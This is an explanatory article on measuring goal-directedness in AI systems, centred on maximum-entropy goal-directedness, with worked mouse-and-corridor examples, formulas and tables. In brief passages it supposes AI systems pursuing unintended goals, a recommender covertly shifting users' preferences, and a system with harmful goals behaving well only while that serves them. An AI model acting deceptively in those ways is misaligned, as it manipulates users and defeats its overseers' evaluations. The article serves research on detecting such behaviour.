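# Behavioral measures of goal-directedness based on counterfactual environments

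## What do these measures measure, and why does the environment matter?

Behavioral measures of goal-directedness quantify how closely a system's behavior resembles the pursuit of a goal. They compare what the system does with what it would do if it had a particular goal. More thorough tests repeat the comparison in a counterfactual environment, an altered version of the system's surroundings, to see whether the behavior changes as it would if the system had that goal.

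Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor walks right and eats a piece of cheese at the right-hand end. It may have wanted the cheese, or it may always walk right. Repeating the same trial can't show which, because the mouse would walk right in either case. Moving the cheese to the left-hand end would show the difference, because only a cheese-seeking mouse would then walk left.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same mouse example throughout. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where it is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The example is simple enough to use for defining the basic terms.

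A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation the system can observe. This mouse can observe two situations and take two actions, so its whole policy is given by the probability that it goes right when the cheese is on the right and the probability that it goes right when the cheese is on the left. These probabilities are 1 and 0 for the cheese-seeker, 1 and 1 for the mouse of fixed habit, and ½ and ½ for a mouse that tosses a coin. An observer who never moves the cheese learns only one of the two. The *environment* is everything that determines what the system observes and what its actions bring about. Here it consists of the corridor, the position of the cheese and the light the mouse sees it by.

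A *utility function* represents a possible goal by assigning a number to each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the preferences unchanged, so assigning 100 to getting the cheese and 0 to missing it represents the same goal. The *candidate goals* are the utility functions that the measurer allows as possible explanations of the behavior. If these may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues point out that there are only three distinct goals: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

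Most of the experiments need more than one step, so they use a *Markov decision process*, a step-by-step decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a corridor nine squares long, the state is the mouse's square and the end where the cheese lies. How the mouse reached that square doesn't affect what happens next. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model a two-dimensional version, in which it moves up, down, left or right on a square grid and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, the per-step form of a utility function is called a reward function.

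### The intentional stance

The usual argument for why success in predicting a mouse bears on whether it has a goal comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how someone might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. They could trace its physical state forward by the laws of nature (the physical stance), or follow its program on the assumption that nothing breaks (the design stance). Both methods are hopelessly laborious for a good chess computer, but one can still work out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the computer to make it. This is the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett also gave the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict that it will go toward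 the cheese without having studied mice in mazes.

A decade later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) set the strategy out as a procedure. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, then works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. This procedure often fails to single out one action, and Dennett did not think it had to. A typical chess position might offer thirty legal moves, of which perhaps six are good. If the opponent plays one of those six, a predictor who considered them equally likely and ruled out the rest gave the actual move a probability of one in six, five times what a random guess among all the legal moves would have given it. The success of the stance is therefore a matter of degree, and the degree can be calculated.

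The intentional stance is more useful for some things than for others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this with three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a mechanism ("start heating if the temperature is below the setting") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The network plays at a high level even without looking ahead through possible continuations,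 so the intentional stance can be useful even for a system that only reacts to the board. The paper then turns the contrast between the two kinds of description into a probability that a system is an agent rather than a device.

Dennett saw that the strategy threatens to work for everything. The lectern in a lecture hall, he suggested, might be a perfectly rational being that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and desires above all to remain there. It should then stay put, and it does. His reply was that we already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance gave us no predictive power that we lacked before. Anyone who wants a measure can take two requirements from this. The score has to record an improvement over some prediction made without the goal, and something has to stop the measurer from cutting the goal to the shape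 of the behavior. (Dennett also held that the success or failure of the stance is a perfectly objective fact, which not everyone grants.)

The environment also matters in Dennett's account. A simple thermostat's mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment, so he thought it odd to say that it has beliefs about heat. If it could also see shivering occupants, had some information about geography, and could choose among fuels and dealers, it would be much harder to use for another task. Unlike a lectern, which stands still in any room, such a system has senses that will drive it into a new internal state when its surroundings change, so that it operates effectively there.

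### The mouse as a causal diagram

On most accounts, pursuing a goal means bringing about a particular effect, so MacDermott and colleagues define their measure on a graph of causes and effects. The mouse example has three variables: *S* for the position of the cheese, *D* for the mouse's movement, and *T* for whether the mouse gets the cheese. An arrow runs from *S* to *D* because the mouse sees the cheese before it moves. Arrows run from both *S* and *D* to *T* because the position and the movement together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. Adding a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes makes the graph a causal Bayesian network. Each table describes a mechanism, and the table for *D* describes how the mouse chooses its movement.

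A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of causes and effects that marks some variables as decisions and some as utilities. To make one here, the measurer marks *D* as a decision, adds a utility that depends on *T*, and deletes the probabilities attached to *D*. Any policy can then supply the missing probabilities, so the measurer can work out how a perfect cheese-seeker or a mouse that chooses by coin toss would fare in the same corridor, and compare the real mouse with them. *T* is the *target variable*, the feature of the world over which the candidate goals are defined. By choosing it, the measurer conjectures that the mouse cares about cheese, but the graph doesn't guarantee this.

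The diagram also shows more than one way to alter an environment. Moving the cheese sets *S* directly, but the measurer could instead change how movement leads to cheese, for instance with a floor that carries the mouse in the opposite direction from its steps. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had the chance to learn about the floor, will walk away from the cheese to reach it, while a mouse with an ingrained tendency to walk toward cheese will keep walking toward it and fail to reach it. Moving the cheese alone would not distinguish these two mice, because both would walk toward it wherever it was placed.

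Psychologists have long used changes of this sort to test real animals. As Abel and Ho describe it, experimenters move the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat stops going to the old place with minimal further training, the experimenters take this as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, they attribute the behavior to habit.

### Four questions about one mouse

People who ask whether a system is goal-directed may be asking which goal it has, how strongly its behavior fits that goal, how capable it is, or whether it represents the goal internally. Even for the mouse, answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

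Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behavior, assuming that the behavior is optimal or at least tends toward the better actions. An observer who can design the environments can in principle identify the agent's goal this way, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent maximizes utility exactly and generalizes perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

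Finding the goal that best explains a mouse's behavior does not show that the goal explains it well. If the mouse chooses by tossing a coin, some goal will still fit its behavior best, but that goal will predict the next toss no better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to identify the goal a system is optimizing, from their own question of how far the system can be seen as optimizing any goal. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, scores how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a utility function than by assuming that actions are chosen uniformly at random.

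A measure of goal-directedness can mistake a lack of ability for a lack of motivation. If a mouse goes toward the cheese in 80 percent of trials, where chance would give 50 percent, it scores 60 percent of the way from chance to a perfect 100. But if it finds the cheese by smell, and its nose picks the correct side only 80 percent of the time, then it did as well as its nose allowed, and its goal-directedness should be scored at 100 percent. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) rests on this distinction. It argues that task performance is better evidence of capability than of goal-directedness, which lies in a system's willingness to use the capabilities it has. The two are hard to separate in practice. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested chose fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, and we cannot tell from that decline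 alone whether the model was pursuing the goal less or finding the route harder to work out.

A score that depends only on an agent's policy in one environment can't show whether the agent represents a goal internally. Suppose one mouse in a plain corridor pictures the cheese and plans a way to it, while another follows two fixed rules, going left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. Their policies in the corridor are identical, so their scores must be too. Abel and Ho use "goal" to mean an internal representation that combines with knowledge of the world to guide rational behavior, and in that sense the rule-following mouse may have no goal. Arghal and colleagues argue that behavioral tests need to be combined with an examination of the model's internal activations. They also raise the possibility that a system with harmful goals might behave well for as long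 as good behavior served those goals.

AI safety researchers are particularly interested in the strength of fit because much of their concern is with systems that might pursue unintended goals. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) observe that a system can do this only if it behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way. Researchers can also test for goal-directedness before they know what the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects a content recommender of trying to influence its users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. A measure that searches over many candidate goals could still test that suspicion.

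### Two choices behind every score

Before computing a score, the measurer must choose the candidate goals and the *environment distribution*, which is the set of environments or starting situations tested and the weight given to each. The corridor example shows how these choices affect the results. It has two candidate goals, getting the cheese and reaching the right-hand end, and we vary how often the cheese is on the right. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each mouse achieves each goal. A mouse that chose its direction by coin toss would achieve each goal in 50% of trials, however often the cheese was on the right.

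| Cheese on the right | Cheese-seeker gets the cheese | Cheese-seeker reaches the right end | Right-walker gets the cheese | Right-walker reaches the right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% of trials | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 50% of trials | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Scored as a cheese-seeker, the right-walker drops from perfect to no better than chance, though its policy is the same in every row. Scored as a seeker of the right-hand end, it is perfect in every row, while the cheese-seeker drops to chance. This dependence on the chosen goal is not limited to the mouse example. MacDermott and colleagues concede that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the candidate goals may refer to the policy's own actions, which is the same problem the lectern raised. They also concede that a system strongly directed at a goal the measurer didn't include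 can get a misleadingly low score.

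## How does maximum-entropy goal-directedness score a policy?

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better, on average, we can predict a policy's actions by assuming it pursues a goal than by guessing uniformly. MacDermott and colleagues, who presented MEG at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, first define it for a single fixed utility function and then extend it to a search over many.

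To test whether a mouse is seeking the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues make a separate prediction for every level of competence a cheese-seeker could have, and use whichever one fits the mouse's behavior best. If they predicted only that a cheese-seeker always gets the cheese, mistakes would have a probability of zero, and a mouse that went to the cheese in 80 percent of trials would refute the hypothesis with its first mistake. Yet such a mouse does much better than chance, and the cheese presumably influences its behavior.

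### From a goal to a prediction

As before, the cheese is equally likely to be at either end, and getting it is worth +1 and missing it −1. A mouse's *expected utility* is the average utility it would get over many trials. This is 1 for a mouse that always finds the cheese, −1 for one that never does, and 0 for one that tosses a coin. The mouse that finds it 80 percent of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Every number from −1 to 1 is the expected utility of some policy, so each stands for a possible level of competence.

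Different policies can attain the same level. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side attains 0.6, and so does a mouse that goes to it with probability 1 when it is on the right and 0.6 when it is on the left. MacDermott and colleagues represent each level by its most random policy, the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a choice is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the action taken. Measured in nats, which use natural logarithms, the entropy of a two-way choice ranges from 0 when the outcome is certain to log 2 ≈ 0.69 when both outcomes are equally likely. The first mouse's policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats. The second's has an entropy of 0 on the right and 0.67 on the left, an average of 0.34, so the first policy represents the level 0.6.

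This preference for randomness comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle is to choose, from the probability distributions that fit what one knows, the one that assumes the least beyond that. Wanting cheese doesn't imply that a mouse is better at finding it on the right than on the left, so a prediction that included this difference would assume more than the goal.

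The principle also has a more practical defense. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a mouse attains 0.6, and receives a penalty of −log *p* for each move, where *p* is now the probability that the forecast gave to that move. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proved that forecasting with the most random policy that attains 0.6 minimizes the worst-case average penalty. In the corridor, a forecast of 0.8 on both sides gives an average penalty of 0.50 for either mouse. Forecasting the lopsided mouse's policy gives an average of only 0.34 if the mouse is the lopsided one. If it is the even-handed one, it will eventually miss some cheese on the right, and the penalty will be infinite because the forecast gave that move a probability of 0.

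When there is only one choice to make, the most random policies all have the same form. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of that action), so this mouse goes toward the cheese with probability

exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)).

A policy of this kind is *soft-optimal*, meaning that it favors better actions without always taking the best one, and is otherwise as random as possible. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly it favors better actions. At β = 0 the mouse chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows its behavior approaches optimal. If β is negative, the mouse tends to avoid the cheese. Each level of competence corresponds to one value of β, so finding the best prediction means finding the best β.

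### Scoring the mouse

For the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best value is β = log 2. The predicted probability of going to the cheese is then exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's own. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50 under this prediction and log ½ = −0.69 under uniform guessing. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. (MacDermott and colleagues label the best-fitting policy with the subscript 0.8, but by their definition the subscript should be the expected utility, 0.6. This doesn't affect the score.) For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is the limit as β goes to infinity. Its moves then have a log-probability of 0, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

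The same calculation gives a score for any mouse that is equally reliable on both sides:

| Probability of going to the cheese | Expected utility | Best-fitting β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The score does not rise in proportion to success. The 0.8 mouse's success rate is 60 percent of the way from chance to perfection, but its MEG is only 28 percent of the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, which helps explain the difference. Each trial with the perfect mouse doubles the odds in favor of the cheese-seeking hypothesis, so seven trials bring them past 100 to 1. Each trial with the 0.8 mouse multiplies the odds by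 about 1.2 on average, so it takes about 24 trials to reach 100 to 1.

The mouse that always walks right finds the cheese in half the trials, so its expected utility and its MEG for the cheese are both 0. No value of β gives a higher score, because any prediction that makes the mouse more likely to approach the cheese gains accuracy when the cheese is on the right but loses more when it is on the left.

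### The definition

The general definition covers any number of decisions. Write Π(*U*) for the set of most random policies, taken over all attainable expected utilities. The MEG of a policy π with respect to a utility function *U* is then

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π(*U*) of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(*D* | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(*D*)|) ) ].

The sum Σ_D runs over every decision *D* the system makes. Pa_D denotes the parents of *D*, the variables with arrows into it in the causal influence diagram, which the system can observe when it chooses. π′(*D* | Pa_D) is the probability that the model policy π′ assigns to the action taken, given those observations. |dom(*D*)| is the number of actions available, so log (1/|dom(*D*)|) is the log-probability of the action under uniform guessing. E_π is an average over what happens when the observed policy π, rather than the model policy, acts in the environment.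 Situations that π often gets into therefore count for more, which is one reason a score can change when the environment does. The maximum selects the level of competence that best predicts π.

The choice of the decision's parents in the diagram can greatly change the score. If the measurer draws the diagram as though the mouse whose nose picks the correct side 80 percent of the time could see the cheese, it scores 0.19, like any other mouse that succeeds in 80 percent of trials. If the diagram instead has an arrow from the smell into the decision, the highest expected utility any policy can attain is 0.6, and the only policy that attains it is to always follow the smell. The mouse now counts as perfect and scores 0.69. So MEG can distinguish a poor sense of smell from a weak desire for cheese, but only if the measurer already knows that the mouse relies on smell and includes this in the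 diagram.

With several decisions in a row, "most random" also needs a more careful definition. Ziebart and colleagues use *causal entropy*, which adds up the entropy of each decision given only what the system could have observed by then. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the entropy of the whole course of events also includes the environment's randomness, so maximizing it favors actions with uncertain results. For example, a mouse offered a firm floor and a slippery one would be modeled as preferring the slippery one, only because it makes the outcome harder to predict.

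### Three properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three desirable properties. The first is that rescaling the utility function does not change the score. For instance, replacing +1 and −1 with 100 and 0 turns *U* into 50*U* + 50, so every policy whose expected utility was 0.6 now has an expected utility of 80. Policies that had the same expected utility before still do, and the most random policy in each such group is also unchanged. The measurer therefore chooses the best prediction from the same set and gets the same score. Only the best-fitting β changes, to a fiftieth of its former value.

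MEG lies between zero and the sum of log |dom(*D*)| over all the decisions. It is never negative because Π(*U*) always contains the uniform policy, the most random policy that does exactly as well as chance, and predicting with that policy scores zero. The upper bound holds because no log-probability is greater than 0, so a prediction can gain at most log *k* over uniform guessing on a decision with *k* actions. A policy reaches this bound if it is the only optimal policy, since it is then also the most random policy at its level of expected utility and predicts itself with certainty.

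The uniqueness condition matters because a policy scores lower when other policies achieve the goal equally well. For example, a mouse that faces four doors and always goes through one with cheese behind it scores log 4 = 1.39 nats if only one door has cheese. If two have cheese, the most random optimal policy splits its probability evenly between them, and the score falls to log 2 = 0.69. It is 0.29 with three such doors and 0 with four, although the mouse succeeds every time, because success at an easy goal is weak evidence of trying. By the same reasoning, longer tasks allow higher scores. In the corridor nine squares long, a mouse that starts in the middle with time for exactly four steps has to get all four right, and scores 4 × 0.69 = 2.77 nats if it does. Scores from tasks of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable unless one first divides them by the maximum or by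 the number of decisions.

The remaining property is that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Suppose the goal is for the cheese to be on the right. Nothing the mouse does affects where the cheese is, so every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that expected utility is the uniform one, so the best prediction is no better than uniform guessing. A score of zero here does not show that the mouse lacks the goal, because zero is also the highest score any behavior could get, an objection Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

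### Doubling the utility

MEG adapts an inverse reinforcement learning method that Ziebart and colleagues introduced to infer goals from imperfect behavior. Their method starts from a list of features, such as how often a mouse gets cheese and how far it walks. It finds the policy that matches the observed average of every feature and is otherwise as random as possible. That policy is soft-optimal for a weighted sum of the features, and the method returns that sum as the inferred reward function.

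Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum-entropy method on a simulated helicopter. They generated five flights of 100 time steps each by adding noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering, then inferred a cost function from the flights. An earlier method, which looked for costs that would make the flights optimal, did poorly because the noisy controller's flights did not match the optimal flight under any cost function. The maximum-entropy method avoided this problem because it does not assume that the demonstrator is perfect.

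MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure that could test any utility function, but this method infers only utility functions that are weighted sums of the chosen features. Researchers often replace the weighted sum with a more complicated function, such as a neural network. Gleave and Toyer report that this seems to work well in practice, but it loses the justification from maximum entropy. MEG keeps that justification by matching the observed policy only on its expected utility, and the utility function can have any form.

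The other problem is scale. Suppose the measurer skips the search for the best β, fixes it at 1, and inserts the cheese utility directly into the formula for a soft-optimal policy. For the perfect mouse, the average log-probability is −0.13. After doubling the utility to +2 and −2 it is −0.018, which is much closer to 0, although the goal is the same and so is the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues give these two figures just before repeating that the MEG is 0.19 under either scale, but 0.19 is the score of the 0.8 mouse, whereas −0.13 and −0.018 fit only the perfect one. Working out both cases shows that doubling the utility can also make the fit worse:

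| Utilities for getting and missing the cheese | Perfect mouse, β fixed at 1 | 0.8 mouse, β fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +½ and −½ | −0.31 | −0.51 |
| +1 and −1 | −0.13 | −0.53 |
| +2 and −2 | −0.018 | −0.82 |
| any, with the best-fitting β | 0 | −0.50 |

With utilities of +2 and −2, the formula predicts a mouse that almost never errs. The 0.8 mouse errs in a fifth of its trials, so its fit is −0.82, worse than the −0.69 of a uniform guess. Someone using this version could make the 0.8 mouse look goal-directed or not by choosing the units of utility.

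This problem is general, because two reward functions can rank policies identically and still lead to different predicted behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions give the same maximum causal entropy policy only if they differ by potential shaping, by moving reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average, or by both. Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number is neither of these changes, so it can change the predicted policy. Yet, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes, it does not change how the reward function ranks policies.

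This dependence on scale does little harm when the aim is to find out what an agent wants. Skalse and Abate also show that if a learner assumes Boltzmann-rational behavior and is wrong only about how random the behavior is, it still infers a reward function that ranks policies correctly. For a single choice, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal behavior are the same. But when the aim is to measure how well a goal predicts behavior, the scale changes the result. Searching for the best β removes this dependence, because the best β changes in inverse proportion to the scale.

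### Finding β over many steps

When a system makes a series of decisions, the value of an action depends on what the system will do afterwards, so the measurer can no longer read a soft-optimal policy off the utilities. *Soft value iteration* solves this by working backward from the last step. Ordinary value iteration, the standard way of finding an optimal policy in a Markov decision process, gives each state the value of the best action available there. The soft version replaces this maximum with

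soft value of a state = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × soft value of each action),

where the soft value of an action is its immediate utility plus the average soft value of the states it may lead to. The system then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its soft value).

In a corridor of five squares, the mouse starts in square 3 and the cheese is in square 5. The mouse has two steps and gets 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. If it is in square 4 with one step left, going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0. With β = log 3 (about 1.10), the weights for these actions are exp(β) = 3 and exp(0) = 1, so the mouse goes right with probability ¾. The soft value of square 4 is log 4 / log 3 = 1.26. If the mouse is in square 2 with one step left, it can't reach the cheese, so both actions are worth 0 and the soft value is log 2 / log 3 = 0.63. At the first step, the weights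 for moving right and left are therefore exp(β × 1.26) = 4 and exp(β × 0.63) = 2, and the mouse moves right with probability ⅔. It reaches the cheese with probability ⅔ × ¾ = ½, compared with ¼ if it moved at random.

A soft value includes a bonus for future randomness, which is why square 4 has a soft value above 1, the most that the mouse can get, and why square 2 is worth anything. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to maximize this combination, the reward plus α times the entropy of the policy, where α plays the role of 1/β. They wanted the robots to learn all the ways of doing a task instead of a single best one. As α shrinks to zero, the bonus disappears and the soft maximum becomes an ordinary one. They also observe that one can drop α by multiplying the reward by 1/α. Changing α is therefore equivalent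 to rescaling the reward, which is the earlier problem of scale.

Algorithm 1 of MacDermott and colleagues uses soft value iteration to find the best β. The measurer starts with any β, computes the soft-optimal policy, and compares its expected utility with that of the observed policy. The measurer raises β if the observed policy does better and lowers it if the observed policy does worse, changing it by the gap in expected utility times a learning rate. The measurer repeats these steps until β converges, then computes the score from the final policy.

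Suppose β starts at 0 and the learning rate is 1. For the 0.8 mouse in the original corridor, the observed expected utility is 0.6 and the model's is 0, so the first step raises β to 0.6. The model's expected utility is then 0.54, and the next two steps raise β to 0.66 and 0.68, converging towards 0.69. For the perfect mouse, the model's expected utility stays below the observed value, so β rises forever. This matters little in practice, because the estimated score at β = 3 is 0.691 and the true value is 0.693.

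The gap works as a guide because it is the exact slope of the predictive accuracy as β changes. Gleave and Toyer show that, in the notation used here, the average log-probability of the observed actions equals β times the observed policy's expected utility, minus β times the soft value of the starting state, plus a constant that does not depend on β. The slope of the first term is the observed policy's expected utility, and the slope of the term subtracted from it is the model policy's expected utility. The subtracted term also curves upward as β increases, so subtracting it from a straight line leaves a curve with a single peak, and the search cannot get stuck on a lower one.

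The formula uses only the observed policy's expected utility, so in a given environment any two policies with the same expected utility have the same MEG. In the five-square corridor, consider a mouse that tosses a coin for its first step and, if that takes it right, always goes right again. It reaches the cheese half the time, just like the soft-optimal mouse with β = log 3, and both score 0.14 nats out of a possible 1.39. MEG does not distinguish them, though an observer might well say that the soft-optimal mouse is mildly interested in the cheese throughout, while the coin-tossing mouse becomes determined once the cheese is close. Among policies that do better than chance, MEG gives the same ranking as average utility, but it adds a common scale on which zero means chance and a high score requires a goal that is hard to achieve by accident.

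### Seekers and avoiders

In the bottom row of the first table, a mouse that never gets the cheese scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always gets it. This follows from the measure's invariance to rescaling the utility, which MacDermott and colleagues prove for negative multipliers as well as positive ones. Multiplying the utility by −1 turns the goal of getting the cheese into the goal of avoiding it, so every policy has the same score for both goals.

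MEG can be as high for a policy that consistently fails at a goal as for one that consistently succeeds. The paper accepts this because MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident. A mouse has to know where the cheese is to miss it every time, so a long run of misses needs an explanation as much as a long run of successes. A system with a MEG of 0.69 for a harmful goal may therefore be avoiding that goal rather than pursuing it.

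MacDermott and colleagues also describe a signed variant that distinguishes seekers from avoiders. It multiplies the score by +1 if the policy's expected utility is higher than that of the uniform policy and by −1 if it is lower. The perfect avoider then scores −0.69, and the mouse that goes to the cheese in only 20 percent of trials scores −0.19. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* also uses a signed scale, on which a system that does worse than random choice gets a negative number. Reporting the best-fitting β along with the unsigned MEG score preserves the same distinction, since β is positive for a seeker and negative for an avoider.

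### What the calculation requires

At every step of the search, the measurer needs to know how much utility the current model policy would get. A record of the observed system's behavior isn't enough, because the model policy may reach states the system never visited. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require the ability to run different policies in the environment and measure the variables that the utility depends on. They do not need an explicit causal model of the environment, so they do not have to worry about hidden common causes that such a model might leave out. A simulator easily meets the requirement, but for a system already operating among real people, trying thousands of other policies in its place would usually be impractical and could be dangerous.

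The observed policy is easier to handle, because the measurer can estimate its part of the calculation from a sample of recorded behavior. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is true for any fixed model policy, but fitting β to the same sample biases the score upward. Suppose a mouse that decides by coin toss happens to go to the cheese in seven trials out of ten. Its true MEG is 0, but the best-fitting β for those trials gives an estimate of 0.08 nats. Any result other than five out of ten gives a positive estimate, and no result gives a negative one to offset it. The bias shrinks as trials accumulate, and the measurer can avoid it by fitting β on one half of the data and computing the score on the other.

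Computing time sets a tighter limit. Each adjustment of β requires running soft value iteration again, over every action in every state at every time step. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments, which used a grid of forty squares, on a laptop. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, so the exact method soon becomes unusable, and the researchers acknowledge that MEG may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. Continuous actions are also harder to handle, because the sum over actions becomes an integral. Haarnoja and colleagues dealt with this by estimating the integral from samples and training a second neural network to draw actions from the resulting policy. Similar estimates could extend MEG to larger problems, but the scores would only be approximate.

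## How much does the score depend on which goals are considered?

When we don't know what a system's goal might be, testing a single utility function isn't enough. MacDermott and colleagues therefore score the policy against a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. The choice of class matters a great deal, because the same mouse can score zero or the maximum depending on which goals are included.

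### From one goal to a class

The definition starts from a set of causal influence diagrams that are identical except for the utility. Each setting of a parameter θ gives one diagram, and so one candidate goal. For every candidate, the measurer finds the most random policy at each level of competence, just as for a single goal. The measurer then pools all these policies and takes the one that best predicts the observed behavior. This amounts to scoring the policy for each candidate separately and keeping the best result:

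MEG_class(π) = max over *U* in the class of MEG_U(π).

MacDermott and colleagues call this unknown-utility MEG, as opposed to known-utility MEG for one fixed goal.

Naming the things a system might care about is usually easier than writing down utility functions for it. Another definition therefore starts from a set of target variables and uses the class of all utility functions over them, meaning every way of assigning a number to each combination of their values.

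The targets must include something that the system's decisions affect, or the score will be zero. They can also include things the system can't affect, and sometimes they must. Suppose a lamp lights up at a random end of an empty corridor, and a trained mouse walks to it. The mouse finishes at each end in half the trials, so no utility function over its final position predicts its moves better than chance. If the lamp is also a target, one candidate goal is to finish at the lit end, and the mouse scores the full 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues note that when an agent takes an instruction as part of its input, the targets must include the instruction to capture the agent's goal-directedness fully.

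Adding utility functions to the class can never lower the score, because the score is the maximum over the class. Adding a target variable can't lower it either, since the new class still includes every utility function that depends only on the old targets. Someone could therefore make a system look more goal-directed by adding candidates, so comparing two systems requires using the same class for both.

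### One corridor, three sets of targets

When the cheese is equally often at either end, the mouse that always walks right scores 0 for seeking the cheese, avoiding it and being indifferent to it, which are the only goals the cheese allows. If the target is instead the mouse's final position, the mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching the right-hand end, because always walking right is the only optimal policy for that goal. A measurer who didn't consider position would miss this goal.

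The table gives the scores of five mice, in nats, for three choices of target variables.

| Mouse | Cheese | Final position | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| always walks right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| goes to the cheese 90% of the time on the right, 70% on the left | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

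When both targets are considered, every mouse that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. The final position and the cheese together show where the cheese was, so a utility function over both can include a separate preference for each situation the mouse may face.

The fourth mouse's score also rises slightly, from 0.19 to 0.23. A utility of 2.20 for cheese at the right-hand end, 0.85 for cheese at the left-hand end and 0 for no cheese reproduces its behavior exactly at β = 1. The mouse may prefer cheese on the right, or it may see badly on its left, in which case the measurer has mistaken poor eyesight for part of its goal.

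### Goals that fit any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how to construct a trivial goal for any deterministic policy. This goal assigns 1 to the action the policy takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. The policy is then the only optimal one, so it has the maximum MEG.

A similar construction works for policies with some randomness. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly soft-optimal for some reward function over states and actions. The simplest such function gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability under the policy. The best prediction of the policy is then the policy itself, and the policy's MEG is the maximum minus its entropy. When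 the class of goals includes all such reward functions, MEG measures only how predictable a system is, so a fully predictable system such as a clockwork toy gets the maximum score.

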